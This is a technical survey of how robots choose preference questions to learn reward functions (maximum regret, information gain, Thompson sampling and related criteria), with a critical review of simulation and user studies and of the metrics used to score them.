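In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person expects to do by deciding after seeing some evidence rather than before. The fall in expected regret equals this value, because a question changes the expected reward of the robot's chosen trajectory but not the expected best possible reward. In the cup task, asking about T1 and T3 raises the expected reward of the chosen trajectory from 6.525 to 6.925, so the value of the information is 0.4 points.

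This value is never negative, because the robot can always keep its old plan. No single question can be worth more than 1.325 points, which is what the robot would save if the person told it their exact weights. Because the value is in points of reward, a designer can compare it with the person's time, if that is also valued in points.

For linear rewards, the robot can skip the regrets and maximise the average reward:

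value of asking = sum over answers of the highest reward any trajectory achieves under the summed weights − highest reward under the current mean weights

To get the summed weights for an answer, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's weights by the hypothesis's probability and by the probability of that answer, then adds the results.

### Where it departs from maximum regret

In the earlier run of questions, the person picks T3 over T1 and then T2 over T3. Both criteria give the same second question. For the third, the maximum-regret criterion selects T1 against T2, but the robot would use T2 whichever trajectory the person picked. Its expected regret would fall from 0.61 to 0.47 if the person picked T2 and rise to 0.92 if they picked T1, and the average would stay at 0.61. The expected-regret criterion selects T2 against T3 again, which lowers the average to 0.53.

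Asking the robot's question about T1 against T2 can still be useful. If the robot asked it twice, two answers in favour of T1 would change the plan, and the average regret would fall to 0.43. A robot that looks only one answer ahead doesn't account for this, and may never ask a question that helps only after a second answer.

The problem gets worse as the robot becomes more confident. After six answers that all fit C, no single answer can change the plan, so every question has a value of exactly zero. A designer could stop the questions here, but the zero applies only to the next question. If the robot keeps asking, it needs a second criterion, such as information gain, to break the tie.

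### The cost of looking ahead

With 200 hypotheses, 200 stored trajectories and four features, the robot has 19,900 candidate questions. For each possible answer to each one, it needs 200 multiplications for the probabilities, 800 for the summed weights and 800 to score the trajectories. Choosing one question therefore takes about 72 million multiplications, compared with about 40,000 for maximum regret. An ordinary laptop can do either in less than a second.

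Computing time becomes a serious problem only if the robot has no stored trajectories and must run its planner after each imagined answer. At 5 seconds per run, choosing one question would take about 55 hours. The stored list avoids this, but the robot can then consider only the plans on it.

### Groups of weights that share a trajectory

Several other criteria are also based on behaviour but don't calculate this value. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, assign probabilities to equivalence regions, which are groups of weights that share one optimal trajectory. Their robot drives through a facility where an operator has marked roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. It must learn how many seconds of delay the operator would accept to follow each rule. The operator compares the current route with a new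 one, and the preferred route becomes the current route, which the robot can use while it is still learning.

The objective is to rule out as many regions as possible. An answer divides the weight space in two. If a region lies entirely on the side the person chose, the answer has probability p. If it lies entirely on the other side, the probability is 1 − p. If the dividing plane cuts through the region, the probability is one half, and the answer on its own neither supports nor weakens that region.

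In the cup task, asking about T1 and T3 splits the possible weights at a speed weight of 0.5, in the middle of T2's region. If each region starts with a probability of one third and the person picks T3, the probabilities become 10% for T1, 33% for T2 and 57% for T3, so the answer doesn't change the probability of T2.

Wilde and colleagues proved that the 2019 method almost surely converges to the user's best route if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The method outperformed one that worked on the continuous weight space in simulations of realistic industrial sites, but they had not yet tested it with users.

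The method no longer spends questions on telling apart weights that lead to the same route, but it treats all differences between routes as equally important. Someone who fits C loses only 0.4 points if the robot confuses T2 with T3, while someone who fits D loses 8 points if it confuses T1 with T3. Maximum regret, which the same three researchers published a year later, also takes the size of the loss into account.

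### Thompson sampling

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, wanted to find a comfortable gait for people wearing a motorised exoskeleton. The wearer has to walk every gait the system proposes, so a bad question is uncomfortable as well as wasteful. The researchers therefore aimed to find the best gait while proposing as few poor ones as possible.

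The program uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one reward function at random from the posterior and proposes the best gait for that function. It then repeats this for a second gait, or compares the new gait with the one the person has just tried. Gaits that are likely to be the person's favourite come up often and unlikely ones occasionally, so the program keeps exploring without a separate rule for it.

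**Example**

With four equally likely cup hypotheses, two random draws give T1 and T3 25% of the time, T1 and T2 25%, and T2 and T3 12.5%. In the other 37.5% of cases, both draws give the same trajectory and the robot has to draw again. At an accuracy of 0.85, the average regret after one question chosen this way is 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.925 after the best question.

Thompson sampling draws each pair of hypotheses with probability proportional to the product of their probabilities. Maximum regret multiplies that product by the pair's symmetric regret and picks the pair with the highest score. Thompson sampling needs only two planner runs per question, but it gives no extra weight to rare mistakes with very high regret.

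Tucker and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of assuming a linear reward. This model gives every gait its own reward and assumes that similar gaits have similar rewards. They tested it on 100 random reward functions over a grid of 900 gaits, with 150 trials each. Learning was slowest when the program compared separate pairs of gaits, which gave only 75 comparisons, about half as many as comparing each gait with the previous one. Letting the simulated user also suggest a change, such as a longer step, helped in every setting. After learning, the model was accurate near the best gait and imprecise elsewhere, as intended.

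The grid becomes too large when a gait has many adjustable parameters. Six parameters with ten settings each would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) restricts each draw to one line of gaits plus those already tried or suggested. However many parameters there are, the program considers at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits in round t, where m is the number on the line.

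"Regret" has two meanings here. Bıyık and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as a way to keep regret low during the questioning, while maximum regret concerns the reward the robot could lose afterwards.

### Letting the designer decide which differences matter

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a measure of alignment f, which scores how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The robot asks the question after which two hypotheses drawn from the posterior are expected to be most alike:

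score = sum over answers of [average of P(answer | H) × P(answer | H′) × f(H, H′)] ÷ P(answer)

The robot averages over pairs drawn from the current posterior, so it doesn't need new samples for each possible answer. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability after the answer. If two reward functions differ only in ways that don't affect f, the robot has no reason to distinguish them.

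Ellis and colleagues tested three measures:

- **Log-likelihood:** whether the two rewards predict the same answers to a set of questions.
- **EPIC distance:** how far apart the rewards are once changes that leave the best policy the same no longer count.
- **ρ-projection:** whether the rewards give similar choice probabilities over a fixed list of trajectories.

The designer can compute these measures using questions or trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if the person compares motions somewhere else.

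The first test used 15 made-up features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting, and 50 random sets of true weights. In the second, a simulated arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient. The user compared motions of one make of arm (Sawyer), and the learned reward had to work for another (Jaco). In the third, the learner used comments on a veterinary forum to learn what counts as good writing, then applied this to a philosophy forum. Simulated users gave the answer that matched their reward about 95% of the time. The new criteria beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. On the forum data, the log-likelihood version did best even when scored by the ρ-projection measure, perhaps because choosing one question at a time is only an approximation.

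These tests didn't include maximum regret. Ellis and colleagues accept that it finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, but object that it needs a planner that works for any reward function. Their three measures don't need one, but they depend on more than the best trajectory. In the cup task, A and B both lead to T1, yet the ρ-projection distance between them is 0.45, compared with 0.65 between B and C. A robot using this measure would still try to distinguish A from B.

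A designer with stored trajectories could set f to the negative of the symmetric regret. Before the first cup question, the average symmetric regret between two random hypotheses is 4.81. It falls to 2.86 after comparing T1 with T3 and to 3.30 after comparing T2 with T3, so this version ranks the questions in the same order as expected regret. This version measures the loss from planning for a random hypothesis, which is higher than the loss from planning for the mean weights.

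The greedy procedure is also guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible improvement, but only if the measure has a mathematical property that common criteria in this field lack.

### Why PAC-EIG avoids the direct objective

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a robot that learns from demonstrations should choose where the expert starts the next one. They considered choosing by expected regret but rejected it for two reasons, one for each form of the objective.

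Expected regret takes too long to compute because the robot would have to update the posterior, plan again and calculate the regret for every possible reward and every demonstration the expert might give. In the largest grid world tested, with 100 states and five actions, one update took about 5 minutes. Even if the expert showed only a single action, checking all 500 state-action pairs would take about 42 hours.

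This reason mostly doesn't apply to comparisons with linear rewards. A comparison has two possible answers, and the robot can reweight its existing hypotheses instead of sampling new ones. If it also has stored trajectories, it doesn't have to plan again.

**Measuring information about total regret can undervalue useful demonstrations.** As a substitute that takes less computation, Bajgar and colleagues considered valuing a demonstration by the information it gives about the robot's regret. Suppose one action earns nothing, and of two others, one earns 50 and the other loses 100, but the robot doesn't know which. It chooses the safe action, and its regret is 50 whichever of the others is better. The robot has nothing to learn about its regret, so the criterion gives no value to a demonstration that would show it which action earns 50.

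This example also applies to comparisons, but only for that substitute. If the robot asks the person to compare the two risky options, an answer with 85% accuracy lowers the robot's expected regret from 50 to 22.5. Selecting by maximum regret would also lead to this question, because the symmetric regret between the two hypotheses is 300.

The paper also gives an example of a 2018 method that asks about the point where the robot's regret could be largest. The robot makes two decisions in a row. The first gains or loses 2 points and the second gains or loses 10. The possible loss is largest at the first decision because it includes the losses from both, so the method asks about that one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the average regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second decision would lower it to 1. Maximum-regret selection for comparisons can make a similar mistake,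 because the largest possible loss may not be the one that a single answer reduces most.

PAC-EIG, the method they chose, breaks regret down by state and action. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the robot's loss is within a tolerance with high probability. For each state, the method labels the robot's action as correct, approximately correct or incorrect relative to every alternative. The robot then asks for the demonstration that gives the most information about these labels. In the example with the safe action, the labels depend on which risky action is the good one, so a demonstration has value again.

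Bajgar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations, which they say is the first for active learning from imperfect experts. They don't claim that the bound is tight, and with the settings of their 100-state grid it is about 9 trillion. In experiments, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached its target by step 50, averaged over 16 random grids. It did much better than the alternatives on those grids because the robot always started from one of two states. The unweighted version did about as well as a method that simply learned the reward. In a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, learning the reward and learning about regret worked equally well.

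### When the reward is a neural network

Most of these methods need a list of hypotheses and a planner that can plan for each one. Both take a lot of computation when the reward is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reduces the computation needed for the hypotheses with a method called PreferenceEKF. It describes the network with 200 numbers instead of thousands of parameters, and updates them with an extended Kalman filter, a technique engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the competing methods retrain on all the answers so far.

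In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than a method that samples the last layer of the network. It predicted the simulated user's answers at least as well as the other methods. It can draw 100 networks with little computation, and the robot uses them to calculate information gain.

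An appendix also tests disagreement and the uncertainty of the predicted answer. Information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random questions with all five learning methods.

The researchers did not include regret among their criteria. They trained each policy for a million steps, so using maximum regret with 100 sampled networks would require 100 such training runs before the first question. Expected regret would also require training a new policy for each imagined answer.

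Better prediction of answers didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had learned the reward, and they matched or came slightly below a policy trained on the true reward. A regret-based criterion is designed to improve this final performance directly, so it may have had little room to help in these tasks.

An approximation that needs less computation would be to take the recorded trajectory that each sampled network scores highest, and to calculate regret among those. This needs no policy training, but the result depends on which trajectories were recorded. The reward scale is also uncertain because, as Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *UBP2*, comparisons show which of two motions is better but not the size of the reward.

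### Regret in robot learning since 2025

Recent work on learning from comparisons often uses regret for something other than choosing questions. Nabail and colleagues, for example, prove a bound on regret, meaning the reward lost over many episodes of practice. Their program chooses pairs of motions with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward, so it concentrates on promising motions, as Thompson sampling does. They tested it on simulated manipulation tasks with simulated answers.

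*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses regret to describe how people answer. The regret of a short piece of motion is the best score still possible at its start, minus both the points earned along the way and the best score still possible at its end. In a delivery game, the researchers taught people to calculate this and then asked which of two paths had the higher "biggest possible final score". Someone who follows this rule may prefer a path that has earned fewer points so far if more points are still possible from where it ends. The answer models used for maximum-regret selection have no term for the score still possible at the end, because they compare complete trajectories.

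*SENIOR* (2025) selects clips that show the robot visibly moving and that differ clearly from each other, because people can't judge much from two clips of an almost stationary arm. None of these studies, nor the 2026 work by Merker and colleagues, chooses comparisons by the regret between reward hypotheses, though others from the same period may.

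## What tests with simulated users found

Researchers usually test a selection criterion on simulated users before trying it with real people. They choose a set of true weights, have a program answer the robot's questions according to those weights, and compare what the robot learned with the truth. They can't make this comparison for a real person, whose weights are unknown. Two simulations, from 2020 and 2021, compare maximum regret with information gain. Which criterion performs better depends heavily on how the researchers score the robot.

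### Alignment, trajectory error and relative reward

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true weights. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, about 0 for a random guess, and −1 when they are opposite. Wilde and colleagues rescale it to a weight error between 0 and 1:

weight error = ½ × (1 − alignment)

The other two measures use the planner. Relative reward is the true reward of the learned trajectory divided by the true reward of the best one. Trajectory error, which papers call path error, starts from costs instead:

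trajectory error = true cost of the learned trajectory ÷ lowest possible cost − 1

In tasks with rewards, the equivalent is one minus the relative reward.

**Example**

In the cup task, a person fits B, with a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on clearance. Two robots have finished learning.

| Learned weights | Alignment | Weight error | Planner returns | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.66, 0.34) | **0.997** | **0.001** | T2 | 0.96 |
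| (1, 0) | 0.919 | 0.040 | T1 | **1.00** |

The first robot estimates the person's weights almost exactly but carries out the wrong trajectory. The second wrongly estimates that the person doesn't care about clearance at all but carries out the right trajectory. The first robot scores higher on alignment, while the second scores higher on relative reward.

Alignment has the same value in every scene, but relative reward applies only to the scene in which the researchers calculated it. Ellis and colleagues raise another problem with measures based on behaviour. Poor final behaviour may come from the step that turns a reward into behaviour rather than from the learned reward.

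Log-likelihood, which researchers can also use with real people, measures how well the posterior predicts answers to questions the robot did not learn from. Its value has no direct meaning, though, and Wilde and colleagues point out that noise makes the results look better than they are. When people answer very erratically, the model gives every possible answer a moderate probability, so a wrong prediction lowers the score only slightly.

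### How far each measure can mislead

The two estimates of a user's weights in section two both had an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights, yet one lost far more reward than the other, and changing the goal reversed their order. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved a worst-case result for each class of measure. As already described, an alignment just below 1 puts no limit on the reward a person can lose. Similarly, however close to 1 the relative reward is in the scene used for learning, the same weights can earn a relative reward arbitrarily close to 0 in other scenes.

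**Example**

The robot that learned (1, 0) has a relative reward of 1.00 in the cup task. In a new scene, it can choose a trajectory with speed 0.1 and clearance 0 or one with speed 0 and clearance 10. It considers only speed, so it takes the first, which is worth 0.07 points to the person. The second is worth 3 points, so the robot's relative reward in this scene is 0.02.

Few designers will meet a scene this extreme. Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations without any learning to find out how often the measures disagree in ordinary tasks. They drew 100 random sets of weights, used some of them as the users' weights, and treated all 100 as estimates a robot might have reached. The simulations covered a small vehicle with three features, the simulated car with four features, and a drink-serving arm with eight features, for a total of 1,000 combinations of user and scene. For each combination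 they calculated a correlation, which is 1 when two measures rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Task | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in one scene with relative reward in others |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Car | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving arm | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

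Each cell gives the mean, with the extremes in brackets. On average, the relationship between alignment and reward is weak, except for the serving arm in the last column. The range matters more than the average, because alignment predicted reward almost perfectly for some users, while for others better alignment went with lower reward.

The plots show alignment failing as a measure in two typical ways. In easy scenes, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the best reward, so alignment made the robot look worse than it was. In other scenes, it made the robot look much better than it was. For one user of the vehicle, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25, on a scale normalised for each plot.

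These results come from fairly simple planning problems. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say they do not know how severe the problem is in more complex settings, or how often it has affected published work. They mainly suggest measuring relative reward in several scenes that the robot did not learn from, and perhaps deliberately searching for the scenes where the robot does worst.

### Driving and navigation in 2020

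Wilde and colleagues tested maximum regret against information gain on three tasks. In the first, a car drives on a three-lane road beside another vehicle. The features are the usual four of heading, position in the lane, speed and distance from the other car. The second task adds features such as distance travelled, sideways movement, acceleration, lowest speed and smallest distance from the other vehicle. In the third, a mobile robot travels through a building where a user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. This task has 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time.

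In every run, the researchers drew the true weights at random, and the simulated person answered according to the logistic model. The robot asked ten questions, and the researchers repeated each experiment 200 times.

| Task | Weight error | Trajectory error | Mean chance of a correct answer: maximum regret, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | lower with information gain | about equal overall | 0.94, 0.84 |
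| Extended driving | little progress with either | lower with maximum regret from question 4 | 0.96, 0.92 |
| Navigation, 19 weights | poor with both | much lower with maximum regret | 0.99, 0.99 |

In the simple driving task, maximum regret had lower trajectory error than information gain between the second and eighth questions, but information gain had slightly lower error at the end. A robot limited to five questions would therefore have done slightly better with maximum regret.

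With more driving features, information gain did better than maximum regret at first but improved little after the sixth question. Its median trajectory error ended at about 0.05, and the upper quartile still reached 0.2. With maximum regret, the mean and median errors were close to 0 by the eighth question, and three quarters of the runs had almost converged.

The gap between maximum regret and information gain was largest in the navigation task. With maximum regret, the robot found the best route in nearly every run after five questions, although a few failures kept the mean error at about 0.05. With information gain, the median error reached 0 only at the eighth question, when the mean was still about 0.15. The robot did not learn the weights well with either method.

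The small size of the navigation problem helps explain this. The planner had at most 32 routes for each pair of start and goal, so a method that asks only about routes can finish in about five questions. The robot didn't need to learn all 19 weights, which would be impossible from five answers.

### Easier questions

The last column of the table gives the probability that the simulated person picks the trajectory that is really better for them. In the simple driving task, this is about 94% with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. The information gain result is close to the 87% that Bıyık and colleagues reported in 2019.

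Maximum regret doesn't explicitly account for how hard a question is, but it tends to select pairs of trajectories with very different rewards, which are easy to compare under the logistic model. In the simple driving task, though, the average chance of a correct answer dropped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions. The two trajectories in those questions were very similar, which Wilde and colleagues took as a sign that learning was nearly complete.

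These probabilities come from the formula that generated the answers. They show that the rewards differed, but not necessarily that a person watching two short videos of a car would see the difference.

### Does the error carry over to new scenes?

Wilde and colleagues also used the 2020 simulations to test whether weight error or trajectory error better predicts how the robot will do in a scene it has not learned from. They drew 40 sets of true weights and 200 estimates of each. They calculated both errors in one driving scene, then the trajectory error in five more scenes in which the other car started from a different state.

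| Task | Correlation of trajectory error with error in new scenes | Correlation of weight error with error in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended driving | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Navigation | none | none |

A weight error below about 0.01 guaranteed good behaviour in every scene. Larger errors were of little use for predicting behaviour, and robots seldom reach an error below 0.01 in ten questions.

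Maximum regret had its clearest advantage in navigation, but that was also the task where the result was least reusable, because navigation's features are local. A route from the entrance to the loading bay crosses only some of the marked areas, so learning the best route there gives hardly any information about the areas between the office and the lift.

The correlation of 0.92 for driving is hard to reconcile with the later average of 0.48 in the same simulated car. Wilde and colleagues appear to have pooled all users into one correlation, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora calculated one for each user and averaged them. Pooling can raise a correlation if some users are easy to please in every scene and others in none. The later study also drew only positive weights and varied the scenes at random. Its rank correlation for the car, which measures only whether the order of the estimates stays the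 same, was higher, at 0.76. The later average is probably the better guide for someone deploying a robot, since the robot has one user, and a good result in one scene does not guarantee a good result for that user in the next.

### Ten features and twenty questions in 2021

The 2021 simulation was designed to compare slider answers with ordinary choices, but it also compared three ways of selecting questions. Wilde and colleagues extended the driving task to ten features, including the lane the car ends in. They drew 71 sets of true weights and ran each with four settings of the simulated slider user, for 284 runs per method. The robot asked 20 questions in each run. The results here are for three-way answers, where the user can pick either trajectory or call them about equal.

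After 20 questions, alignment was 0.77 with information gain, 0.67 with maximum regret and 0.64 with random questions. Relative reward was 0.97 with both active methods and 0.94 with random questions. An appendix gives intermediate results, with slightly different final values.

| Questions asked | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: maximum regret | Alignment: random | Relative reward: information gain | Relative reward: maximum regret | Relative reward: random |
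|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Information gain was clearly better on alignment, where maximum regret did only a little better than choosing questions at random. On relative reward, maximum regret was ahead of information gain by 0.02 after five questions and behind by 0.02 after twenty. Individual runs varied much more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for both methods after five questions. Because of this variation, and because the 284 runs used only 71 different sets of weights, the early lead is too small to show which method is better at that point.

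**Example**

In the cup task, alignment can stop improving before it reaches 1, even though the robot already behaves correctly. Suppose a person who fits B never makes a mistake, and picks T1 over T3 and then T1 over T2. The weight on speed must then be at least two thirds. The planner returns T1 for all such weights, so every remaining symmetric regret is zero. If the robot takes the middle of the range, 0.83, its alignment is 0.98 and its relative reward is 1. Further questions could bring the alignment closer to 1, but maximum regret gives the robot no reason to ask them.

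The gap in alignment is tiny with two weights, but ten weights can be wrong in many more directions without affecting the best trajectory.

Random questions did surprisingly well, raising relative reward from about 0.5 to 0.93. Choosing questions carefully added another 0.03 to 0.05. All three methods chose from the same 200 trajectories, each of which was the best one for some set of weights, so even a random pair compared two sensible ways of driving. A designer who has already planned such a set of trajectories can get most of the benefit by asking random questions.

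Maximum regret did worse than random questions on log-likelihood when the simulated answers were fairly reliable. Wilde and colleagues explain that maximum regret concentrates on trajectories close to the best, while the test questions were random pairs, many of them between two mediocre trajectories. In the earlier example, a robot that knows the person wants T1 may still be unable to predict whether they would prefer the slow trajectory S to T3. When the simulated answers were noisier, the three methods had almost the same log-likelihood.

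The researchers saw the same pattern in two further simulations, with the original four driving features and with an arm that serves drinks.

### Weighing the two simulations

In 2020, the inventors of maximum regret tested it themselves using trajectory error, the measure it was designed to reduce. The 2021 study is less open to bias because its two lead authors, Wilde and Bıyık, had each helped invent one of the competing criteria, and its main claim was about sliders.

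**Candidate questions.** In the 2020 driving tasks, information gain chose from pairs of random trajectories and maximum regret from pairs of optimal ones. Wilde and colleagues report that information gain did no better in these experiments when they gave it the optimal trajectories, even though the 2021 results show how much a pool of optimal trajectories helps. In navigation, where maximum regret had its largest advantage, both methods used the same pool because information gain did very poorly with random routes.

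In the 2020 tests, information gain used the exact formula that the simulated person used to answer. Maximum regret used only the cruder fixed-accuracy model, which makes its results more impressive. In the 2021 tests, every method used the correct model, which may be one reason why information gain caught up.

The simulated users in both studies cared only about the listed features, with weights that the robot could represent. They never got tired or changed their minds. The 2020 study drew the weights uniformly from all directions, so some simulated drivers wanted the car not to follow the road. Real drivers' preferences surely cluster, so a criterion that does well on average over all possible drivers may do better or worse on real ones.

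Both studies score the robot in the scene it asked about, which favors maximum regret. The method's advantage might well have disappeared if the researchers had moved the navigating robot to a new start and goal after ten questions, since they found no correlation between errors in different scenes.

In both studies, maximum regret was at least as good as information gain at finding a good trajectory within ten questions, and information gain was at least as good at finding the weights. Maximum regret's large lead in the 2020 study did not reappear in the ten-feature task of the 2021 study. Neither study shows how the result would change with both hundreds of possible trajectories and 19 weights.

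### Tests by other groups

Several later studies compare information gain with criteria related to maximum regret. The closest is *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its method chooses questions that give information about the differences between behaviours that might be optimal, so, like maximum regret, it ignores differences between weights that don't matter for the task. The researchers adapted the driving task and, as in 2020, built their pool of questions from the best behaviours for 200 reward functions. Over 30 random seeds, their method found a better policy with fewer questions than the alternatives, but its advantage over plain information gain was small, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task. This agrees with the 2020 finding for four driving features, where maximum regret and information gain performed about equally well.

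*POLAR* (2022) compares information gain with regret minimisation, a criterion meant to keep the person's experience good during the questioning. On artificial test functions, regret minimisation sampled more highly valued options, and information gain spread its samples more evenly while avoiding bad options. Each criterion had its own test function and measure of success, so the results don't show which is better.

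*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) simulates 100 users who each rank four trajectories 30 times, with 8, 16 or 32 features. It compares information gain, an evolutionary search method and a combination of the two on alignment, regret and quality. Quality is the average true reward of the trajectories the user has to look at.

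Maximum regret would probably score badly on quality at the start. In the cup task, its first question compares T1 with T3, which are worth 5.0 points on average over the four hypotheses. The other two possible questions average 5.9 and 5.6. A person who wants speed has to watch the arm move slowly around them at maximum distance, because someone else might want that.

Ellis and colleagues say that maximum regret finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, but they base this on the 2020 paper, so it adds no new evidence.

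### Is information gain the state of the art?

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from 2026, claims that information gain is the state of the art for rewards with few parameters. It cites three works, including a 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues and a 2024 article by Bıyık, Huynh and others on rewards modelled as Gaussian processes. In the 2019 paper, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in every simulated environment, with or without an "About Equal" option. Bıyık and colleagues confirmed this in 2020 in four simulated environments, using alignment as the measure.

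The third is the work of Ellis and colleagues, which is an odd choice because they call information gain the state of the art but use it as a baseline, and their own criteria beat it.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that information gain learns the weights faster than volume removal does. It doesn't show that information gain finds the best trajectory faster than maximum regret, which is the comparison that matters to a designer with one task and a good planner. The new experiments in the 2026 paper don't make this comparison because they leave out maximum regret. They also score methods by log-likelihood, the measure on which maximum regret did worse than random questions in 2021.

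Designers can run the comparison on their own task with the software library by Bıyık and colleagues, which contains both criteria, though the paper that introduces it reports no results. The most useful test would measure relative reward after five, ten and twenty questions, in the scene where the robot learned and in several others.

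## What studies with people found

In the tests of maximum regret described so far, a program answered the robot's questions. Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies with people in 2021, but they chose the questions by information gain or at random. None of the other studies in this section tested maximum regret with people either. They still give some idea of how people would respond to its questions, which resemble those of other criteria in some ways and differ in others that people notice.

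### Easy and difficult questions

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in three tasks. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and about a simulated machine that tosses a small object into baskets. Twelve people answered questions about a real robot arm that reached for an object among obstacles. In each task, every person answered 15 questions from each criterion. The questions came in random order, and nobody knew which criterion had produced which question. Participants first ranked the features by importance to help them answer consistently.

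After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, while information gain rarely did. Bıyık and colleagues report that this difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing machine (p < 0.005), but not for the arm.

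In simulations with the logistic answer model, volume removal led to more wrong answers than information gain, and real people then found volume removal's questions harder. This agreement is mildly encouraging for maximum regret, because the evidence that its questions are easy depends on the same model. But the difference in difficulty between volume removal and information gain is large, and none of these studies tested whether people would notice the smaller difference that the simulations found between information gain and maximum regret.

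### Ten questions about serving a drink

In the two 2021 studies, a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, brought a drink to a customer. Wilde and colleagues prepared 120 trajectories that differed in which of three drinks the robot served, the orientation of a pan in front of it, whether the drink passed over or behind the pan, and the arm's height and speed. Because of the pandemic, participants compared pairs of videos online. Before the first question, they wrote down their preferences for each factor.

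Eighteen people took part in the first study and 14 in the second. For each method, they answered ten questions, watched the best trajectory for the learned weights, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their preferences. The prediction score in the table is the log-likelihood of each person's answers to ten further random slider questions, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Study | Type of answer | Questions chosen by | Prediction score | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
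|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 people | slider | information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First, 18 people | slider | random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First, 18 people | three-way choice | random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second, 14 people | slider | information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second, 14 people | three-way choice | information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

Information gain was clearly better than random questions at predicting answers (p < 0.001). People also liked the resulting trajectories more, though this difference was only just significant (p ≈ 0.05). Wilde and colleagues made this comparison only with slider answers. With three-way choices, satisfaction was 3.9 for random questions and 4.2 for information gain, but these ratings came from two different groups of people, so they are only weak evidence of a difference.

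If the logarithms are natural, a program that gave each of the slider's 21 positions the same probability would score −30.4. The best robots therefore predicted the exact position people chose only slightly better than that program, and the others did worse. The robots may still have correctly predicted which of the two trajectories a person preferred.

Wilde and colleagues repeated the comparison in a way that depended less on the slider. They used only the first seven answers for learning and tested the robot on three slider questions and three three-way choices. Information gain still did better than random questions, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.098).

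People were also less consistent than the simulated users. From a pilot study with three people, Wilde and colleagues estimated that slider answers had a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of their simulations used 0.1, and the high-noise ones used 0.3. In the noisy driving simulation, information gain, maximum regret and random questions almost tied on prediction. With real people, whose answers were noisier still, information gain easily beat random questions. The tasks were different, but these results are a reason not to assume that a tie or lead in simulation will reappear with people.

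Maximum regret would probably have scored badly on prediction, as it did in the simulations with reliable answers. Satisfaction is much closer to its objective, but the satisfaction ratings left little room for improvement. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions are enough to find a person's best trajectory in this task, and that a more complex task might be needed to show a difference between the methods.

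People rated the slider harder to use than the three-way choice, with ease scores of 3.8 against 4.5 in the first study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second (p < 0.01). Their ratings of expressiveness did not differ significantly, although the robot learned more from the slider.

### Judging the learned trajectory

A rating from 1 to 5 is a rough measure because a person who has seen only one result may be satisfied with it and still prefer another. In their 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues let people compare the results directly. At the end of the car and tossing tasks, each participant watched a trajectory learned with information gain and one learned with volume removal, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the information-gain trajectory fitted their preferences better. On average, participants preferred the information-gain trajectory in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers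 left the real arm out of this comparison because finding its best trajectory would have taken too long.

The survey's wording may have slightly favored information gain. Going by the paper's description, the statement always named the information-gain trajectory as the better one, and some people tend to agree with whatever a survey states. Swapping the two trajectories in the statement for half of the participants would remove this bias.

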